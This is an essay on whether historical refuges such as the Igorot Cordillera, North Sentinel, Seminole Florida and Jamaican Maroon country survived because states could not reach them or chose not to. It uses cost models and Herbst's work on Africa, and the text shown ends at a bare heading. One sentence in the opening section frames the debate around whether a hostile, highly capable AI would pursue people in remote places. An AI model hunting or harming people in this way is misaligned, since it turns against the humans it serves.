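# Whether historical refuges survived because states could not reach them or chose not to

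## What "could not" and "chose not to" mean, and how to tell them apart

For most of recorded history, states governed only part of the land they claimed. Peoples in mountains, forests, deserts and swamps paid no tax and obeyed no official. Some lived this way for centuries, and some were within a day's walk of a garrison. A refuge is a place whose people lived outside the effective rule of nearby states for generations. Historians and political scientists disagree about why refuges lasted, and two examples show how much the reasons can differ.

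The Igorots are the peoples of the Cordillera Central, the mountain range of northern Luzon in the Philippines. Spain ruled the lowlands around them for more than three centuries. The Igorots mined gold, and the Spaniards reached the mines within five years of founding Manila. The historian William Henry Scott's *The Igorot struggle for independence* (1972) lists the forts the Spaniards built in the gold country in 1620, 1623, 1624 and 1668. None lasted, and no Spanish garrison managed to stay until the army had repeating rifles.

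North Sentinel is an island in the Andaman Sea, ten kilometres wide and two hours by boat from the main Andaman island, whose capital has more than 100,000 people. The Indian government puts North Sentinel's population at 50, while *US tourist arrested for entering forbidden Indian island* (Godbole, 2025) gives about 150. Nobody doubts that the Indian navy could land there. *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (Arab News, 2026) describes officials landing with gifts of coconuts between 1986 and 2004. An American who spent five minutes on the beach in 2025 served 25 days in jail, because the policy is now "eyes on, hands off".

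There are three competing explanations for why refuges survived. The value explanation is that rulers left the land alone because ruling it cost more than it yielded, as Jeffrey Herbst's *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa* (2000) argues for that continent. The access explanation is that rulers wanted the land, but their armies could not get there, feed themselves and stay. The preference explanation is that rulers had the means to take the land but kept their distance for political or moral reasons. The dispute has revived because forecasters and AI researchers now disagree about whether a hostile and highly capable AI would bother to pursue people in remote places.

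### Value, cost and resources

Here, reach means what a state could do in a place if it used all the resources it can, and willingness means how much of that ability it wants to use there. Much research measures reach and assumes willingness. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, an essay about research on civil wars, describes the usual assumption that all states seek a monopoly of organised violence within their borders, and that some succeed while others fail. In *Standoffish States*, Slater and Kim (2015) doubt that all states seek this monopoly. They argue that where a government is absent, its leaders may lack the inclination to govern as well as the capacity.

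Whether a state can reach a place also depends on what it is trying to do there. EC Philippines' *The Igorot Struggle for Independence* (2018), a repost of Scott's essay, describes the destruction of Tonglo, an Igorot village whose people had driven out a friar. In 1759 three detachments of lowland soldiers took three weeks to get there, shelled the village for five hours and burned it so completely that no trace remains. The survivors moved deeper into the mountains and did not surrender. The Spaniards could therefore destroy a village in the mountains more than a century before they could govern the range.

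The comparison itself needs three quantities. The value of control, V, is all that a ruler gains by controlling a place: revenue, labour, safety from raids, and denial of the place to rivals. The cost of control, C, is the cost of conquering the place plus the cost of holding and administering it. R stands for the resources that the ruler can muster for the purpose. A ruler takes the place if

V > C and C ≤ R.

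"Could not" means that C is greater than R, or that no amount of spending would succeed because something necessary, such as a medicine, does not yet exist. "Chose not to" means that C is no greater than R, but V is less than C.

Taxes alone are a poor measure of V, because holding a territory can also protect the land behind it. Herbst quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly on European rulers, who kept a fortified buffer zone around their secure territory, "possibly run at a loss". Such a zone may be a good investment even if its revenue doesn't cover its cost.

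C has a timing problem. A ruler pays for conquest at once and for administration every year. Herbst treats conquest and consolidation in Africa as separate processes with separate costs, because wars there were mostly not about territory and did not leave behind the organisation and infrastructure that wars left in Europe. The costs of conquest fall due straight away, he notes, while rulers can put off some of the costs of consolidation. Write K for the one-off cost of conquest, v for the yearly yield and h for the yearly cost of holding the place. Over T years, conquest pays if

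(v − h) × T > K.

If h exceeds v, the ruler never breaks even, however easy the conquest. If v exceeds h by 20 a year and conquest costs 600, the ruler breaks even after thirty years, which is longer than most reigns. The ruler also needs the 600 at the start, so he may be unable to take a place this year even if it would be well worth having over two generations.

C, the difficulty of conquest, depends largely on whether the inhabitants decide to fight, so it can't be read off a relief map alone. Scott gives an example from the Caraballo Sur, the mountains south of the Igorot country. The people of Buhay lived on rock so steep that they needed ladders to climb home, yet they always welcomed the Spaniards. Six kilometres away, Aritao lay on the open plain of the Magat valley, and its people fought the Spaniards off from behind stone walls until 1745. Scott criticizes other historians for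 attributing Igorot independence to "history or geography", which leaves out the Igorots' own part in it.

Herbst makes a different objection to simple cost models, such as Richard Auster and Morris Silver's model, in which a state expands until its average costs begin to rise. Such models take the meaning of control as given, but states can agree among themselves on what counts as controlling territory. C is far lower if a flag and a customs post on the coast are enough than if the ruler must police every village. Anyone estimating C therefore has to state what the ruler was trying to achieve.

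### Why most cases fall between the two

Most historical cases don't fit neatly into either inability or choice as the formulas define them, because R is rarely a fixed sum. A ruler can usually raise another tax or move a regiment from another frontier. In those cases, "we could not" means "we could not without giving up something we wanted more".

According to EC Philippines' text of the essay, there were never more than 2,000 Spanish soldiers in the Philippines, while the population paying tribute grew from 500,000 to 5 million between 1572 and 1872. The number of soldiers may have been a hard limit for a governor in Manila, but it was closer to a decision for the king in Madrid, who was fighting in Europe. Whether Spain "could" have held the Cordillera in 1625 therefore depends on whether R is the governor's or the king's.

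The United States government recorded why it stopped pursuing the Seminoles of Florida. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, it had spent more than $40 million and moved more than 3,000 Seminoles west by the end of the war in 1842, and about 300 people remained. In May of that year President John Tyler told Congress he was calling off the pursuit, in a message preserved as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Indian hostilities in Florida*. He believed that no more than 240 Seminoles were left, about 80 of them warriors. Their small number made them harder to find in the swamps, and he thought further attempts to capture them by force were impracticable "except by the employment of the most expensive means".

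Tyler told Congress that finding the last few dozen fighters would cost more than the result was worth, not that the army had reached its limit. He had a cheaper alternative, which was to post a defensive line and encourage armed settlers to move in behind it. Yet the cost was so high only because the swamps and the Seminoles' scattered, mobile way of life made them hard to reach. The Seminoles who stayed therefore owed their survival both to poor access and to the government's judgment that removing them was not worth the expense, and it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

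### A valley with invented numbers

A made-up example shows where the two explanations differ. A valley would yield a ruler 100 a year in taxes and labour. Holding it would cost 150 a year, including the cost of conquest spread over the years. Two kingdoms border the valley. The rich ruler can spare 400 a year for it, and the poor ruler can spare 120.

As things stand, neither ruler takes the valley. The rich ruler could, but would lose 50 a year. The poor ruler cannot pay for it and would have no reason to want to. The people in the valley see no difference between the two borders.

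| What changes | V | C | Rich ruler (can spare 400) | Poor ruler (can spare 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 150 | Stays out | Stays out |
| A track opens | 100 | 110 | Stays out, since it would lose 10 | Could now pay, but stays out |
| A proper road opens | 100 | 80 | Takes the valley | Takes the valley |
| Prospectors find silver | 300 | 150 | Takes the valley | Wants it and cannot hold it |
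| Silver and the track | 300 | 110 | Takes the valley | Takes the valley |
| Valley people raid a neighbouring district | 190 | 150 | Attacks or annexes | Attacks, but cannot annex |

The track lets the poor ruler afford to take the valley, but he leaves it alone because it is not worth 110. He sends tax collectors only after the proper road pushes the cost below 100. If the valley has silver, he has wanted it all along and takes it once the track is built. The access explanation therefore predicts that a refuge will fall as soon as the ruler can afford to take it, while the value explanation predicts that it will survive until the cost drops below what the place is worth, which may be much later.

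If the roads stay the same but prospectors find silver in the refuge, the rich ruler moves in at once, with the same army and mule paths he had the year before. The poor ruler may also try, and be ruined by the attempt, but he is no more able to take the refuge than he was before.

Raids also raise V. Suppose they cost the neighbouring district 90 a year and that governing the valley would stop them. Control is now worth 190, though the valley is as poor as ever, and annexing it leaves the rich ruler 40 a year better off. But a punitive expedition, in which troops attack and then go home, may be cheaper. If expeditions cost an average of 20 a year and prevent 70 of the 90 in damage, they leave either ruler 50 better off. Either ruler would then attack the valley repeatedly without ever governing it.

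### Tests that separate the explanations

If access was the obstacle, easier access should end the refuge. But as the table shows, a large enough improvement in access ends the refuge under the value explanation too. The test is most useful in two kinds of place. One is land that rulers had plainly wanted for a long time, where the access explanation predicts a quick conquest once the means arrive. The other is poor land that stayed ungoverned for decades after a railway or a steamer could have carried troops to it, which is evidence against the access explanation and for the value explanation.

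The discovery of something valuable is a cleaner test, because it raises V without changing technology. If low value had kept the state out, the refuge should end soon afterwards. If the state had been unable to get in, the discovery should bring more attempts and more failures. The test is imperfect because a discovery can also raise R, since lenders will advance money against silver that they would never have advanced against millet. Prospectors may also do part of the conquering at their own expense.

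Looking at whether poor peoples posed a threat tests a narrower version of the value explanation, that poor land is safe because it has nothing to take. If V includes safety from raids, rulers should still attack poor peoples who raid. If rulers ignored even raiders, either they could not reach them or the raids did too little damage to justify a response. The test looks for attacks rather than attempts to govern because, as the valley example shows, a ruler may benefit from punishing people even when governing them is not worthwhile.

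The preference explanation is the hardest to test because a ruler's scruples can be counted as part of V or C, which makes any choice look profitable. It makes a distinct prediction only if V and C are limited to material gains and costs. A ruler who stays away by preference should then do so even where control would be profitable, or should spend money on keeping others out. India does spend money on this. NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019) reports that a minister told parliament that year that coast guard ships and aircraft and police boats keep watch around North Sentinel, and that the government does this out of respect for the islanders' way of life. A government that stayed away only because the island was unprofitable would not pay for these patrols. But a few dozen hunter-gatherers on a small island have little that an Indian government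 could want, so India has never had to give up a large gain to leave them alone.

The motive is less clear in Taiwan, which China's Qing dynasty annexed in the seventeenth century. The Qing court did not try to control the whole island and kept Chinese settlers out of aboriginal areas because it hoped to avoid frontier disputes, according to Bookish Asia's *Taiwan's Imagined Geography*. The court may have preferred to keep its distance, or it may have judged that such disputes would take too many soldiers and too much silver.

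### What survival and failure reveal

A refuge may have survived because a ruler could not reach it, chose not to, or both, so survival alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Location doesn't help much either. Refuges cluster in rugged, thinly populated country, which yields little and is hard to cross, so the value and access explanations both predict refuges in the same places. Herbst's account includes both explanations, because sparse settlement in Africa meant that there were few people to rule and that each was more expensive to rule.

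Failed conquests are more informative. A ruler who sends an army shows that he wants the place, and if the army is beaten, he also shows that he could not take it with that force. The size of the attempt gives a rough lower bound on V. If the poor ruler in the invented example spends 60 on an expedition with one chance in three of success, he must value success at 180 or more, unless he is a gambler or has misjudged the odds. Rulers misjudge the odds often enough to seriously weaken this inference, and a small raid by an ambitious captain is poor evidence of what his king wanted. The absence of attempts is weaker evidence still, since a ruler who expects to lose may never march.

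Spanish attempts to enter Igorot country ranged widely in size. In 1625 Martin Quirante took 85 Spaniards to carry off gold samples, twice as many as had gone to conquer the Ilocos coast in 1572, along with 1,750 Chinese, Japanese and Filipinos. Philip III had written to the archbishop of Manila that working the Igorot mines was the chief remedy for his treasury. In 1668 the governor ordered an expedition to show no interest in any gold it found and to leave the mines for later, so that the Igorots would think he wanted only to convert them. Scott uses these orders to reject the idea that the Spaniards did not want the mountains, and for this period he is plainly right.

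After 1668 the case is less clear than Scott allows. The government gave up on expeditions to the mines because, in his words, they had been "so expensive and so unproductive". Officials made that judgement about V and C after learning C from experience. When an officer proposed an attack on the Igorots in 1796 and promised an easy victory, the governor reminded him to include the pensions for the widows and mothers of the dead.

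Control then became more valuable to Spain. In 1780 it set up a tobacco monopoly, the first thing in two centuries to make the colony profitable, and the Igorots undercut it by smuggling tobacco across the mountains. Between 1829 and 1839 Colonel Guillermo Galvey marched through the Cordillera burning fields and villages. Scott attributes the marches to the discovery in 1836 that tobacco revenue in the Ilocos provinces had fallen by 66 percent, but they had begun seven years earlier, so officials were presumably concerned about the smuggling before they had the figure. This was decades before the repeating rifle. The survivors in the district of Benguet became the first Igorots whom Spain listed as subjects, but the smuggling continued. Spain established permanent garrisons in Ifugao and Kalinga only in the 1890s, after the Remington had replaced muskets that hardly worked in the rain.

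## The view that ruling sparse land did not pay

Spain kept returning to the Cordillera for gold and tobacco, but most sparsely populated land had neither. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst wrote *States and Power in Africa* (2000) about rulers surrounded by such land. Its opening chapter, *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, sets out the main argument. Precolonial kings, colonial governors and the presidents of independent countries all had to project authority over inhospitable territory that held few people. Herbst thinks most of them ruled a core firmly and spent little on the rest, because governing the rest closely would have cost more than it brought in. He sees the same difficulty in other sparsely settled regions, and mentions that people associated the hills of Mexico and the northern frontier of Russia with freedom from the state.

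### What low density costs a ruler

Taxes and recruits come from people, but officials and soldiers have to cross land to reach them. Herbst therefore starts with population density. These are some of his figures, in people per square kilometre, which he calculated from the midpoints of a demographer's estimates.

| Region | 1500 | 1750 | 1900 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 13.7 | 26.9 | 62.9 | 99.9 |
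| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| China | 13.4 | 22.2 | 45.6 | 91.1 |
| Former Soviet area | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.6 |
| Latin America | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 16.3 |

To reach 10,000 people in 1900, a government had to cover about 160 square kilometres in Europe, at 62.9 people per square kilometre, and about 2,270 in sub-Saharan Africa, at 4.4 people per square kilometre, or 14 times as much land. If each district is a circle with the official's post at its centre, the edge is 7 kilometres away in Europe and 27 in Africa. An official could walk to the edge and back in a day in the European district but would need two days in the African one.

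How much more it costs per person to rule sparse land depends on what the ruler is paying for. If he has to patrol the land, the cost per person rises with the area, so it is 14 times as high. If the main expense is travelling out from the centre, it is about four times as high. Herbst commits to neither figure and says only that controlling a given number of people was always more expensive in Africa.

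Higher costs produce a loss only when they exceed revenue. Suppose a ruler needs one post for every 500 square kilometres, and each post costs as much as 5,000 people pay in tax. The ruler breaks even at ten people per square kilometre. In 1900 each post would have had more than 31,000 taxpayers around it in Europe but only 2,200 in Africa, less than half the number needed. Europe had already passed ten people per square kilometre by 1500, while Africa reached that density between 1900 and 1975. The post and tax figures are invented, but some threshold exists wherever costs rise with area and revenue rises with population. In *The Territorial Expansion of the Colonial State*, Pierskalla, De Juan and Montgomery (2019) attribute to Herbst the argument that controlling remote and thinly peopled areas often cost colonial governments more than the extra trade and taxes were worth.

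The exceptions within Africa mostly fit this view. The Great Lakes region and the Ethiopian highlands could feed dense populations, and they have the continent's longest traditions of relatively centralised states. Their rulers also sometimes managed to control their peripheries directly.

Herbst adds that the land itself raises the cost of ruling. A single West African country can run from the coast through forest and savannah to near-desert, so its government needs several ways of ruling, while a European government could manage with one. Rapids and seasonal shallows interrupt most of the rivers, and the coastline has few inlets for the size of the interior. People in northern Africa had wheeled vehicles in ancient times but gave them up because nobody could build the necessary roads across such distances and terrain.

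The argument depends heavily on these other costs, since density can't explain why Europeans conquered Latin America first. In 1500 the two regions were almost equally sparse, and Latin America was much further from Europe. Herbst attributes Africa's late colonisation partly to its daunting geography, which brings him closer to the access explanation than his table does. The value of the land probably mattered too. Latin America was sparse on average, but the valleys of central Mexico and the Andes were crowded, and they were among the first places on the mainland that the Spaniards took.

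### Costs that a ruler can put off

Herbst distinguishes the costs of conquest, which a ruler must pay immediately, from those of consolidation, which he can postpone. If he puts off roads and local government for generations, people in a conquered territory may hardly notice that it has a government. Herbst also describes costs that depend on the scale of what a ruler attempts. A ruler can take in a neighbouring district with the soldiers and clerks he already has, but he needs a whole new set for a distant province.

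*Something New out of Africa* (Sharman 2023) describes an invasion that shows how much easier it can be to conquer a kingdom than to hold it. In 1590 the sultan of Morocco sent an army across the Sahara against Songhay, a kingdom on the Niger River. The Moroccans won the decisive battle the following year, after Songhay's outlying vassals had dropped their allegiance. They then spent twenty years trying to pacify the kingdom, and failed. To keep it, the sultan needed subordinates who would go on obeying him from across the desert, but his commanders drifted away and became slave raiders.

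This is also part of why Herbst rejects models such as Auster and Silver's, in which a state expands until its average cost begins to rise. Suppose a central government costs 100 a year, and the first district adds 10, the second 20, the third 30 and so on. The average cost per district falls from 110 with one district to 50 with four or five. With six it rises to about 52, so the state stops at five.

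If neighbouring states agree that a flag and a small post costing 5 a year amount to control, the average cost falls with every district added, and the state has no reason to stop expanding. Economists can treat a small firm as unable to affect the market price, but Herbst denies that states are similarly powerless. Even African states, which were among the weakest in the world, helped set the rules about what counted as control. Rules that make control this cheap put more people inside state borders without bringing any more of them under effective government.

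### Why European rulers held poor land at a loss

Europe was also sparsely settled until the late Middle Ages, and its rulers had little reason to fight over land. From the fifteenth century, starting in Italy, populations grew until land was worth more than the money and men it took to conquer. Herbst then follows Charles Tilly in arguing that rulers who expected attack had to raise taxes and soldiers from their own people, and had to hold remote districts because an enemy could come through them. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, complained that his military advisers would garrison the moon against an attack from Mars if he let them. Frederick the Great called frontier fortresses the "mighty nails" that held a ruler's provinces together.

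War also changed what rulers could afford. In a 1990 article, Herbst cites a study of English state finances between 1688 and 1815, which found six large jumps in revenue, each at the start of a war. Revenue did not fall back to its old level after each war because the government had already paid to set up the tax system and could keep it running cheaply. A king who had raised an army against his neighbours therefore had more officials and money afterwards for governing the hills in his own territory.

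African rulers fought often, but Herbst argues that they seldom fought for territory. Open land was available to everyone, so armies captured women, cattle and slaves and brought them home. A ruler who lived off outsiders had less need to tax his own remote subjects. Unlike many European kings, he also had no rival waiting to seize an empty frontier, so he could leave a district ungoverned if it would not pay for itself.

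In *Violent Development*, the historian Richard Reid (2012) agrees that African wars were generally fought mainly over people, but adds that they were also fought over farmland, pasture, minerals and water. Some land was therefore valuable, and a ruler might want a well or salt deposit while ignoring the country around it.

Where captives are valuable and land is cheap, a ruler may gain nothing by governing a thinly settled district and a great deal by raiding it. According to Sharman, overseas demand for slaves grew massively from the late seventeenth century and made raiding more profitable than other work. The West African states of Dahomey and Segu became powerful by seizing and selling people. Perhaps half of all Africans lived in stateless communities of a few hundred people each, and such communities lasted until the twentieth century, though the slave trade affected many of them deeply.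 Herbst's argument explains why no king administered these communities, but it does not imply that kings left them in peace.

### Colonial rule from the coast

Colonial governments offer a better test than precolonial ones because they had industrial economies behind them. By 1900, 28 of the 44 colonial capitals in Africa were on the coast. Britain ruled Nigeria from Lagos, which had 18,000 people in 1901, rather than from Ibadan, which had about 200,000. Herbst takes this as a sign that Europeans cared more about communication with Europe than about extending their power inland.

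A coastal capital is weak evidence by itself that a government chose not to govern the interior closely, since a government that could not get inland would also have built one. A capital outside the territory is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the government was not trying to govern closely. The French, for example, governed Mauritania from Saint-Louis, and the British governed Bechuanaland, now Botswana, from Mafeking.

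Colonial rule also reached the interior late. Herbst quotes the historian Catherine Coquery-Vidrovitch, who found that colonial penetration "had barely begun" at the start of the twentieth century. The economist W. Arthur Lewis thought the countryside had no continuous politics before the Second World War. Herbst's explanation is that the colonisers did not want to reproduce the ties between city and countryside they had at home. They were mostly in Africa for a few years and expected to leave.

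Colonial governments reached much further where white settlers expected to stay. Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, built what Herbst calls a remarkably efficient and brutal state, which took land from many Africans and shielded the settlers from market competition. This is some of his best evidence, because it suggests that governments found the means to control a colony when Europeans there wanted the land, and that other colonial governments could have done more than they did. But settlers went where Europeans could farm and stay healthy, so those places may have been easier to control as well as more valuable.

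Colonial governments also spent money where, by Herbst's reasoning, they should have saved it. Pierskalla and colleagues found that officials in German East Africa kept sending scarce resources to remote areas that had shown no economic promise.

### Whether Herbst means "could not" or "did not want to"

Herbst uses both explanations, calculation and inability, often close together. He says that African rulers could weigh the costs and benefits of extending their power more finely than Europeans could, because no enemy forced them to act. He also describes rivers that boats can't navigate and states that can't control their own territory. In a passage from the book that Sharman quotes, Herbst combines the two explanations, saying that for precolonial states, putting significant assets in the hinterland was "neither viable nor relevant". This means both that a king who tried to do it would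 have failed and that he had no reason to try.

It is very hard to tell whether precolonial kings whose armies and messengers travelled on foot could not rule sparse land or chose not to. Herbst mostly describes colonial governments as choosing not to, and the settler colonies support him. But a colonial governor with a small budget may have been unable to do what his government at home could have paid for and didn't.

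The evidence from after independence suggests mainly that states were unable to govern sparsely populated land. Herbst reports that the long economic crisis that began in the late 1970s destroyed much of many African governments' revenue. Tax collectors, census takers and agricultural advisers disappeared from many rural areas. Zimbabwe's army had long been considered one of the more competent on the continent, but a parliamentary report found that only 5 percent of its vehicles worked. Herbst also cites the political scientist Michael Bratton, who thought that political elites wanted to extend the state's authority over scattered rural people and that the peasants were determined to resist. R, the resources a ruler can muster, had collapsed, but the wish to govern remained. The absence of officials from a village in 1990 is therefore poor evidence that it was not worth governing.

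A further difficulty with treating density as the cause is that rulers affected it. Herbst takes density as given and says that explaining it is beyond his competence. But people moved away from kings they disliked, and the slave trade removed millions from the continent. By Herbst's figures, density in sub-Saharan Africa rose by about 40 percent between 1500 and 1750, while it nearly doubled in Europe. Some land may have been sparsely populated partly because of what nearby states did to the people there. The inhabitants could also purposely raise the cost of ruling them. Henn and Robinson (2025) argue in *Africa as a Success Story* that African societies deliberately organised themselves to prevent centralisation.

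A region's average population density is also a poor guide to refuges that, like the Cordillera, lie beside well-populated country. Herbst's reasoning can still apply to such a place, but only if it is based on the density and terrain of the mountains themselves and takes into account anything there that a ruler might want.

### Chege's objections

In his 2004 review, *Political Science as an Obstacle to Understanding the Problem of the State*, Michael Chege accuses Herbst of explaining a whole continent's politics by one cause. He calls Herbst's book a marriage of Victorian geopolitics and fashionable rational choice theory, and finds it condescending about what African leaders can do. He would rather look country by country at poor leadership, reckless policy, manufactured ethnic hatred and foreign meddling.

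Herbst denies being a geographical determinist. He writes that leaders had a variety of paths open to them, and that he holds the environment constant to study their decisions. This only partly answers Chege. If kings, governors and presidents all had real choices and nearly all ended up with thin rule over the interior, then in practice geography explains most of the outcome. That is a bigger problem for Herbst's larger aim of explaining why African states are weak than for the narrower question of why remote places went ungoverned.

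Chege's best counterexample is Australia. It has two people per square kilometre, compared with 28 in sub-Saharan Africa when he wrote, and only 7 percent of its soil is arable. It has fought no border wars as an independent country. Chege says that, by Herbst's reasoning, it should be the most politically desolate place on earth. He concludes that the initiative of state-builders matters far more than nature or war.

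Chege's own figures provide part of the answer, since nearly 60 percent of Australians live in the south-east corner of the continent, where a government can reach them without crossing the desert. Australia is also a settler society, and Herbst treats settler societies in Africa as an exception. It is also rich enough to keep police and roads in places that will never pay for them. These points support the idea that cost matters, but they weaken the case for measuring it by average density, because two countries with the same average can differ enormously in what it costs to reach most of their people and in whether they can pay.

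Chege's other comparison is with the Middle East, which has had many wars over territory. He cites research finding that war there set back state-building. He also writes that the Middle East and North Africa are more densely populated than Europe, which is hard to reconcile with Herbst's figures for 1975 of 14.1 people per square kilometre in North Africa and 99.9 in Europe. His point about war does not depend on that claim, and it is a fair objection to anyone who expects war to strengthen states everywhere. It is a weaker objection to the argument about frontiers, since a government weakened by war may still keep soldiers on worthless land for fear of the army on the other side.

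Chege is angriest about Herbst's treatment of violence. He says Herbst described both the conquest of Africa and its decolonisation as "astonishingly peaceful", and he cites the German extermination of the Herero in Namibia, the horrors of King Leopold's Congo, and a British officer in Kenya who recorded in 1902 that he had ordered his men to kill every living thing except children. In the opening chapter, Herbst uses the phrase only about the transfer of power at independence, and only outside the settler colonies. But the massacres matter to Herbst's theory regardless of how he used the phrase. They show that a colonial government with few officials and little interest in governing could still kill on an enormous scale, because it could pay for soldiers to destroy a district without paying for anyone to run it.

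## The view that states could not get there

The view that states could not reach refuges rests largely on the problem of supplying an army. Before railways, the people and animals carrying an army's food overland ate part of the load, and over a long enough distance they ate all of it. This problem applied even when a state meant to destroy a district and not govern it, because the soldiers still had to eat on the way there and back.

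### How strength falls with distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding called the general idea the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a state's usable military power falls with distance from its home base. Suppose a kingdom can field 1,000 men at its capital and loses the use of 40 of them with each day's march, because some fall ill or desert and others stay behind to guard the road. If a people with 200 fighters lives in the hills, the kingdom outnumbers them only within twenty days' march of the capital. If each defender is worth three attackers on ground he knows, the limit shrinks to ten days.

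The hill people's strength also falls as they come down to the plain, so each side can be stronger at home. Boulding noted that forward bases make the decline less steep. He thought cheap transport, aircraft and missiles had greatly reduced it in the twentieth century.

Food explains much of the gradient. A porter who carries 25 kilograms, eats one kilogram a day and has to walk home again can hand over 25 − 2*d* kilograms after *d* days. That is 15 kilograms at five days, 5 at ten, 1 at twelve and nothing at twelve and a half. A garrison of 100 men who each eat a kilogram a day needs 67 porters constantly on the road if it is five days out, 400 at ten days and 2,400 at twelve.

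Depots extend the range. Suppose they are five days' walk apart and each porter carries food only from one to the next. He sets out with 25 kilograms of food, eats 10 on the round trip and leaves 15, so three-fifths of the food that leaves one depot reaches the next.

| Days' march from base | Porters to feed 100 soldiers, no depots | Porters to feed 100 soldiers, depot every five days | Kilograms leaving base for each one delivered, with depots |
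|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 67 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 400 | 178 | 2.8 |
| 15 | Impossible | 363 | 4.6 |
| 20 | Impossible | 672 | 7.7 |
| 40 | Impossible | About 5,850 | 60 |

Doubling the distance from 20 to 40 days multiplies the number of porters almost ninefold, and the table leaves out the depot guards, who also need food. With depots and enough porters, a ruler can feed soldiers at any distance, but the number of porters required soon becomes absurdly large.

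Animals and wagons improve these figures less than one might expect. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series on military supply by the historian Bret Devereaux, puts a mule's load at about 130 kilograms. The mule eats that much in 57 days if it can graze and in about 20 if it can't. One wagon doubles the distance thirty infantrymen can cover, from 120 to 240 miles. They need six wagons to cover about 400 miles, and more wagons than men to double the distance again. Wagons also need good roads. Where a route had no water, each soldier needed another three kilograms a day, and in practice the army could not take it. Boats were the great exception because they need no fodder, but they helped only where a river or coast led to the right place.

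Armies therefore had to collect most of their food locally, as ACOUP explains, and they could do that only where people farmed. Suppose 10,000 soldiers march 15 kilometres a day and strip the land for five kilometres on either side. At Herbst's density for Europe in 1500, about 2,050 people live in the area covered each day, and the army has to take about 5 kilograms of food from each. At his density for sub-Saharan Africa, 285 people live in that area, and the army has to take 35 kilograms from each, more than a month's food.

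Low density thus limits a ruler's reach as well as his tax revenue. A party of 100 men could live off either strip, so sparse country keeps out large armies much better than it keeps out raiders.

### Braudel's mountains

In *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949), the French historian Fernand Braudel argued that the civilisations of the plains could spread over huge distances on level ground yet fail to climb a few hundred metres. Landlords, judges and tax collectors became scarcer with altitude, as did lowland languages and religions. Mountain people who did convert often kept their older beliefs. But Braudel still saw the mountains as connected to the plains, since their people came down to sell cheese and wool, work the harvest and serve as soldiers for lowland princes.

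He also describes the mountains as poor, so his account fits the view that states did not think them worth taking about as well as the view that states could not reach them. Refuges that a government was desperate to destroy are a better test.

### Why slaveholders' wars are the best test

Maroons were people who escaped slavery in the Americas and formed their own communities. The term also covers their descendants. Slaveholders had strong reasons to destroy these communities. They lost a worker with each escape, Maroons raided plantations for tools, weapons and women, and a free village in the hills was proof to everyone still enslaved that escape was possible. It is therefore implausible that planters left Maroons alone out of indifference or respect.

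Slaveholders everywhere wanted much the same thing, so differences in what happened to the Maroons depended a good deal on how easily colonists could reach them. In *Maroon Communities in the Circum-Caribbean*, De Groot, Christen and Knight compare the colonies of the region. On Barbados, sugar came to cover 70 percent of the island and the militia could patrol the rest, so people who wanted to escape left by sea. Settlers on Antigua attacked a fortified camp of about twenty houses in 1687 and routed its inhabitants. On St Thomas, Maroons lived in sea cliffs until planters cleared the forest and hunting parties drove them out. Communities lasted far longer in the mountains of Jamaica and in the forests of Suriname, which extended south for hundreds of kilometres.

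Terrain only partly explains why refuges survived. British Guiana had the same kind of forest as neighboring Suriname, but its planters greatly reduced the number of Maroons by the end of the eighteenth century. They paid Amerindians 300 guilders for the right hand of each Maroon killed. A colony that could hire people who already knew the forest needed far fewer porters and depots.

### Jamaica, 1655 to 1739

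When the English took Jamaica from Spain in 1655, people the Spanish had enslaved went into the mountains, and others later joined them from English plantations. By the 1730s there were two main groups. The Windward Maroons lived in the Blue Mountains in the east, and the Leeward Maroons, under a leader named Cudjoe, lived in the Cockpit Country, a region of steep limestone hills in the west. De Groot and colleagues estimate that the two groups together had about 1,000 people.

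The Jamaican colony spent heavily trying to destroy the Maroons. *After the Treaties*, a thesis on Maroon society in Jamaica, cites contemporary estimates that the conflict cost more than £200,000, and the National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* gives £240,000 over forty years. Either figure amounts to at least £200 for every Maroon alive when the conflict ended. The colony's Assembly also passed 44 laws against the Maroons between 1696 and 1734, and two regiments of regular soldiers arrived in 1730 to fight alongside the militia.

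These forces could reach Maroon towns, but they caught very few people there. In 1734 they captured Nanny Town, the main Windward settlement. Early writers claimed that the militia killed hundreds of Maroons, but a captain's report to the Assembly, cited in the thesis, lists six prisoners and two dead. The Maroons soon retook the town, and it changed hands several times. The colony also armed enslaved men to accompany its expeditions, and many deserted to the Maroons.

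In 1739 Colonel John Guthrie captured Cudjoe's town, but its people withdrew further into the hills. Guthrie reported that they were in places "impossible for us to force any Advantages", and offered peace. Governor Edward Trelawny was willing to free those born in the woods but not those who had fled from masters. Cudjoe refused to give them up, and the governor's council told Guthrie to get the best terms he could. The treaty recognised the freedom of all Cudjoe's people and gave them land. In return they promised to hunt future runaways and help defend the island. The Windward Maroons signed a less generous treaty in 1740.

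The Maroons may have been close to defeat when the colonists, who thought they could not win, offered peace. Decades later, Cudjoe told the planter Edward Long that his people had been surrounded and starving when the offer came. Long had an obvious interest in a story that flattered the planters, but Maroon oral history also includes accounts of people eating their food raw because smoke from a cooking fire would have given them away. The Assembly judged how hard it would be to win from its own losses because it could not see the Maroons' losses. It also feared that the Maroons would ally with Spain, and planters had already abandoned several estates.

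The British fought in the same hills again in 1795, this time against a single Leeward town with about 660 people. A new governor sent an infantry regiment of 1,000 men, militia, and troops he had diverted from a convoy bound for Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people had overthrown their masters. He feared the revolution would spread. His troops suffered heavy casualties in ambushes for five months, according to de Groot and colleagues. The Maroons surrendered when they learned that he had brought more than a hundred tracking dogs from Cuba. He then deported them to Nova Scotia, although he had promised not to. The hills were no easier to cross than in 1739, but the government was more frightened, had more troops at hand and faced only some of the Maroons.

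### Suriname, 1730 to 1793

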